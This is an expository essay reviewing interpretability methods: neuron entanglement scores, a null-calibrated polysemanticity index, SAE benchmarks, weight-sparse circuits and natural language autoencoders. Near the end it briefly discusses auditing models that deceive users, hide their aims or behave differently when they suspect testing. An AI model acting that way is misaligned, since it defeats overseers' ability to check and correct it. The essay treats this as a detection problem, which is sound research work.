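Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, do assign a score to each neuron, in language models with billions of weights. They wanted to know which neurons suffer most when engineers prune a model, which means setting many of its weights to zero to save computation. Their score compares a neuron's outputs with a bell curve. After scaling the outputs to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, they calculate the Wasserstein distance,

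W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

where F⁻¹(z) is the value below which a share z of the neuron's outputs lie, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the same for the bell curve. Most neurons have a nearly bell-shaped distribution and a small distance. A few have a very irregular one, and Sawmya and colleagues call them *entangled*.

They relate the shape to what a neuron computes through a second measure, *mapping difficulty*, which is high when the neuron maps similar inputs to very different outputs. For every pair of inputs, they divide the difference in output, scaled by its median, by the distance between the inputs, scaled by its maximum. Mapping difficulty is the average of these ratios. The two measures were highly correlated. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the Wasserstein distance also tracks mapping difficulty more closely than simpler descriptions of a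 distribution's shape do.

Some of this correlation may come from how the measures are defined. If all pairs of inputs are about equally far apart, mapping difficulty depends only on the ratio of the average to the median difference in output. That ratio rises when most outputs lie close together and a few lie far away, and such a distribution is also unlike a bell curve.

The pruning results are more independent. When Sawmya and colleagues pruned only the 3% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distance in Llama 3 8B, the model got much worse at predicting text and at reasoning tasks. Pruning the same number of random neurons, or of those with the largest weights or the most variable outputs, did far less damage. However, the comparison is complicated because the pruning algorithm removed somewhat more weights from the neurons with high Wasserstein distance.

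They then grouped each layer's inputs into clusters and pruned a separate copy of the weights for each cluster. This is a form of splitting, because each copy handles only one kind of input. In Llama 2 7B, with 90% of the weights removed, an entangled neuron with a distance of 0.524 improved by 77% over ordinary pruning, while an ordinary neuron with a distance of 0.050 improved by 18%. The ordinary neuron had less room to improve, though, because ordinary pruning already reproduced its outputs well.

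The distance seems useful for predicting which neurons are hard to simplify, but it doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has. A neuron that outputs 1 for one concept, found in 1% of inputs, and 0 otherwise is perfectly monosemantic, but its distance from the bell curve is about 0.85, higher than that of the entangled neuron above. A neuron that adds up a hundred small, unrelated signals would have nearly bell-shaped outputs and a distance close to 0. Sawmya and colleagues treat every neuron as polysemantic to some degree and use "entangled" for those with an especially hard mapping.

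### Groups of examples that chance wouldn't produce

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, test whether a unit's strongest examples form distinct groups. For each channel of an image network, they take the 50 patches that activate it most, turn them into vectors with CLIP, and sort the vectors into between two and five clusters. They then calculate three scores:

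- S measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch, it compares the average distance a to other patches in the same cluster with the average distance b to the nearest other cluster, as (b − a)/max(a, b).
- Q measures how closely the clusters match the dataset's class labels.
- D measures how clearly each cluster fits one of 1,602 text prompts. It is the gap in similarity between the best prompt and the second best, averaged over clusters.

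To find out what chance would produce, they recalculate each score 20 times on randomised data. They express the real score as a number of standard deviations above the random average, z, and squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1 with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The index is the product

PSI = σ(z_S) · σ(z_Q) · σ(z_D)

A unit at chance on all three scores gets 0.5³ = 0.125. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the index ranked a real channel above a randomised one 98.7% of the time.

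Comparing a score with chance is a good idea, and PRISM, for instance, would benefit from it. But one of the three comparisons doesn't work as described. Gupta and Kumar randomise the data for S by rotating all of a unit's vectors together. This leaves every distance between the vectors unchanged, so the clusters and their separation stay the same. The control therefore can't show whether the clusters are better than chance, and it is hard to see how S alone could perfectly separate real channels from randomised ones, as the paper reports.

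The other two scores depend on human categories. Q uses class labels, and D is higher for clusters that have an obvious name, so a unit that mixes two unnamed concepts would tend to score low. D also doesn't compare the clusters' names with each other, so two clusters of dogs could both clearly fit "dog" and get a high score. Since the 1,602 prompts consist of 267 terms in six phrasings each, the best and second-best prompts may often be the same term phrased differently.

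Gupta and Kumar also ran an intervention on ten channels with high scores. In each picture, they replaced the patch that most activated the channel with another patch from the same cluster, and the activation rose by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range. A patch from an unrelated channel lowered the activation, and so did a patch from the same channel's other cluster. The latter result is odd, because a channel that responds to two concepts should be activated by a strong example of either. The replacement may have clashed with the rest of the picture, but the result doesn't straightforwardly confirm that the channel has two meanings. The test also measured only the channel's own activation, so it doesn't show how the network uses that activation.

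The rankings were also fairly unstable. The ranking from 40 patches correlated with the original ranking from 50 at only about 0.42, and switching to another version of CLIP's text network gave a correlation of 0.21 for D.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses a simpler test, in which a language model acts as judge. It sees several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. Nobody writes a label, so a clumsy description can't lower the score. The test measures whether the judge can see what the examples have in common. A unit for "pr" in encoded web addresses would fail unless the judge decoded them. A unit that responds to a mixture of gulls and sedans could also pass, because a judge shown three gulls, a sedan and a spoon might well choose the spoon if other gulls and sedans had made the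 pattern clear.

### Shorter explanations

A set of units can also count as better if it allows a shorter description of the network. In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey propose judging SAEs by *description length*, the amount of information a receiver would need to rebuild the activations to a given accuracy. Splitting a unit makes the list of units longer, so it counts as an improvement only if it shortens the rest of the description by more.

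In the earlier example with three colours and three shapes, nine combined units gave a sparser description than six separate ones, but the six give a shorter description. If all nine combinations are equally common, identifying the right one takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits with either set of units, and the list of six units is shorter than the list of nine. The result depends on the data as well as on the network. If only three of the nine combinations ever occurred, three combined units would give a shorter description than the six separate ones.

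MonoQPM already uses a version of this idea. It chooses the number of concepts in a unit using the Bayesian information criterion, half of which approximates a description length when there are many examples. However, that description is of the clusters of pictures, not the network's computation.

One way to measure the length of an account of a model's computation is to count the parts of the model that a task needs. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained *weight-sparse transformers*, language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They gave the models small tasks, such as closing a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping performance at a set level, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. These circuits were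 roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

Circuit size is relevant to polysemanticity because a unit that responds to unrelated things brings in connections the task doesn't need, and the network may use further units to cancel the false evidence. But a small circuit for one task doesn't show that its units each have one meaning. A neuron that detects quotation marks in one task could do something unrelated in another without changing the size of the first task's circuit. Making the weights sparser made the models less capable at a given size, so the method can't yet show how ordinary large models work.

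### Usefulness to an investigator

All these scores rest on the assumption that a cleaner set of units will eventually help someone. *SAEBench* (2025), by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues, tests this more directly, with eight evaluations and more than 200 SAEs. Some evaluations test practical tasks, such as removing a particular kind of knowledge from a model. Improvements on the usual measures, like reconstructing activations with few active units, didn't reliably improve results on these tasks. *Matryoshka* SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activations with small subsets of their units as well as with all of them, did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at keeping concepts separate.

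A harder test is whether SAEs beat methods that don't try to separate features. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 datasets in which a classifier predicts a property of a text from a language model's activations. The classifier received either SAE units or the raw activations. They focused on cases where SAEs ought to help, such as when there are few examples or many wrong labels. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of simple methods didn't consistently improve results.

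In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, who also worked on that study, and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argue more generally that researchers should choose tasks with a measurable outcome and compare new methods with simple alternatives, because it is easy to be fooled by explanations that only look convincing. Researchers can then evaluate a method without deciding what a feature really is. An auditor trying to catch a model that deceives its users, for example, may not care which of two equally useful ways of dividing up the network is correct.

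I find this persuasive for choosing tools but less so for counting meanings. A classifier can detect a property from a thousand mixed neurons without anyone learning what any one of them does. The tasks in the comparison with simple methods also used properties that people had already named and labelled. An SAE might still be better at finding patterns nobody had thought to look for, and a benchmark of known patterns would hardly measure that.

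### Text graded by reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) in 2026. NLAs combine description in words with a predictive test, and they describe a whole activation vector rather than a single unit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains and criticises the method.

An NLA has two parts, both adapted from the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes a few short fragments of text. The second, the reconstructor, reads that text and outputs a vector ĥ. Training the two together reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

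FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. NLAs for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8, each on a single layer.

This score does not require the verbalizer to write readable English. To keep its output readable, the researchers first trained it on summaries, written by Claude, of the text before each activation. They also penalised it for drifting from that style.

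The text does carry information that affects the model. In one test, a description of Claude's state at the end of a line of verse mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Their example is a description with two claims, that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second could be true, false or missing without affecting the score. The second claim can affect the score only by moving the reconstructed vector closer to the original or further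 away, which doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

A good reconstruction doesn't show whether a unit is polysemantic, because the things in its description could be separate concepts or instances of a single unnamed one. In the modular addition example, a list of the numbers that activate the unit might be enough to rebuild its activation, but a reader of that list would count several meanings and not learn that the unit follows one wave.

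The evidence for the objection is suggestive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that reconstruction depends on a claim's closeness to the text instead of its truth. The trends were noisy, and nobody ran the same test on the disputed claims, which are about what the model was doing. The examples with interchangeable explanations are thought experiments.

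The original researchers had already acknowledged that NLAs invent details and that the rate of invention stayed flat during training. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes, treating them as hypotheses, and checking them by other means, as they did in their own case studies. In one, descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated responses.

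This answers the objection when another check is available. Šekrst and Geld reply that one often isn't available in the cases that matter most, such as when a model hides its aims or suspects it is being tested. Experiments can show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that the state is a belief about being tested, since it might only track the artificial style of the prompts.

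The proposed remedy adapts the "rabbit" experiment. A researcher would edit only the explanatory claim in a description of the state, then reconstruct a vector from each version. If the vectors are the same, the score gives that claim no support. If they differ, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as expected if the claim is true. This could rule out many false explanations with little effort. But even if the behaviour changes as expected, the model might only be responding to the new wording as it would to an instruction, so the prediction would have to be specific enough to distinguish that from a correct explanation.
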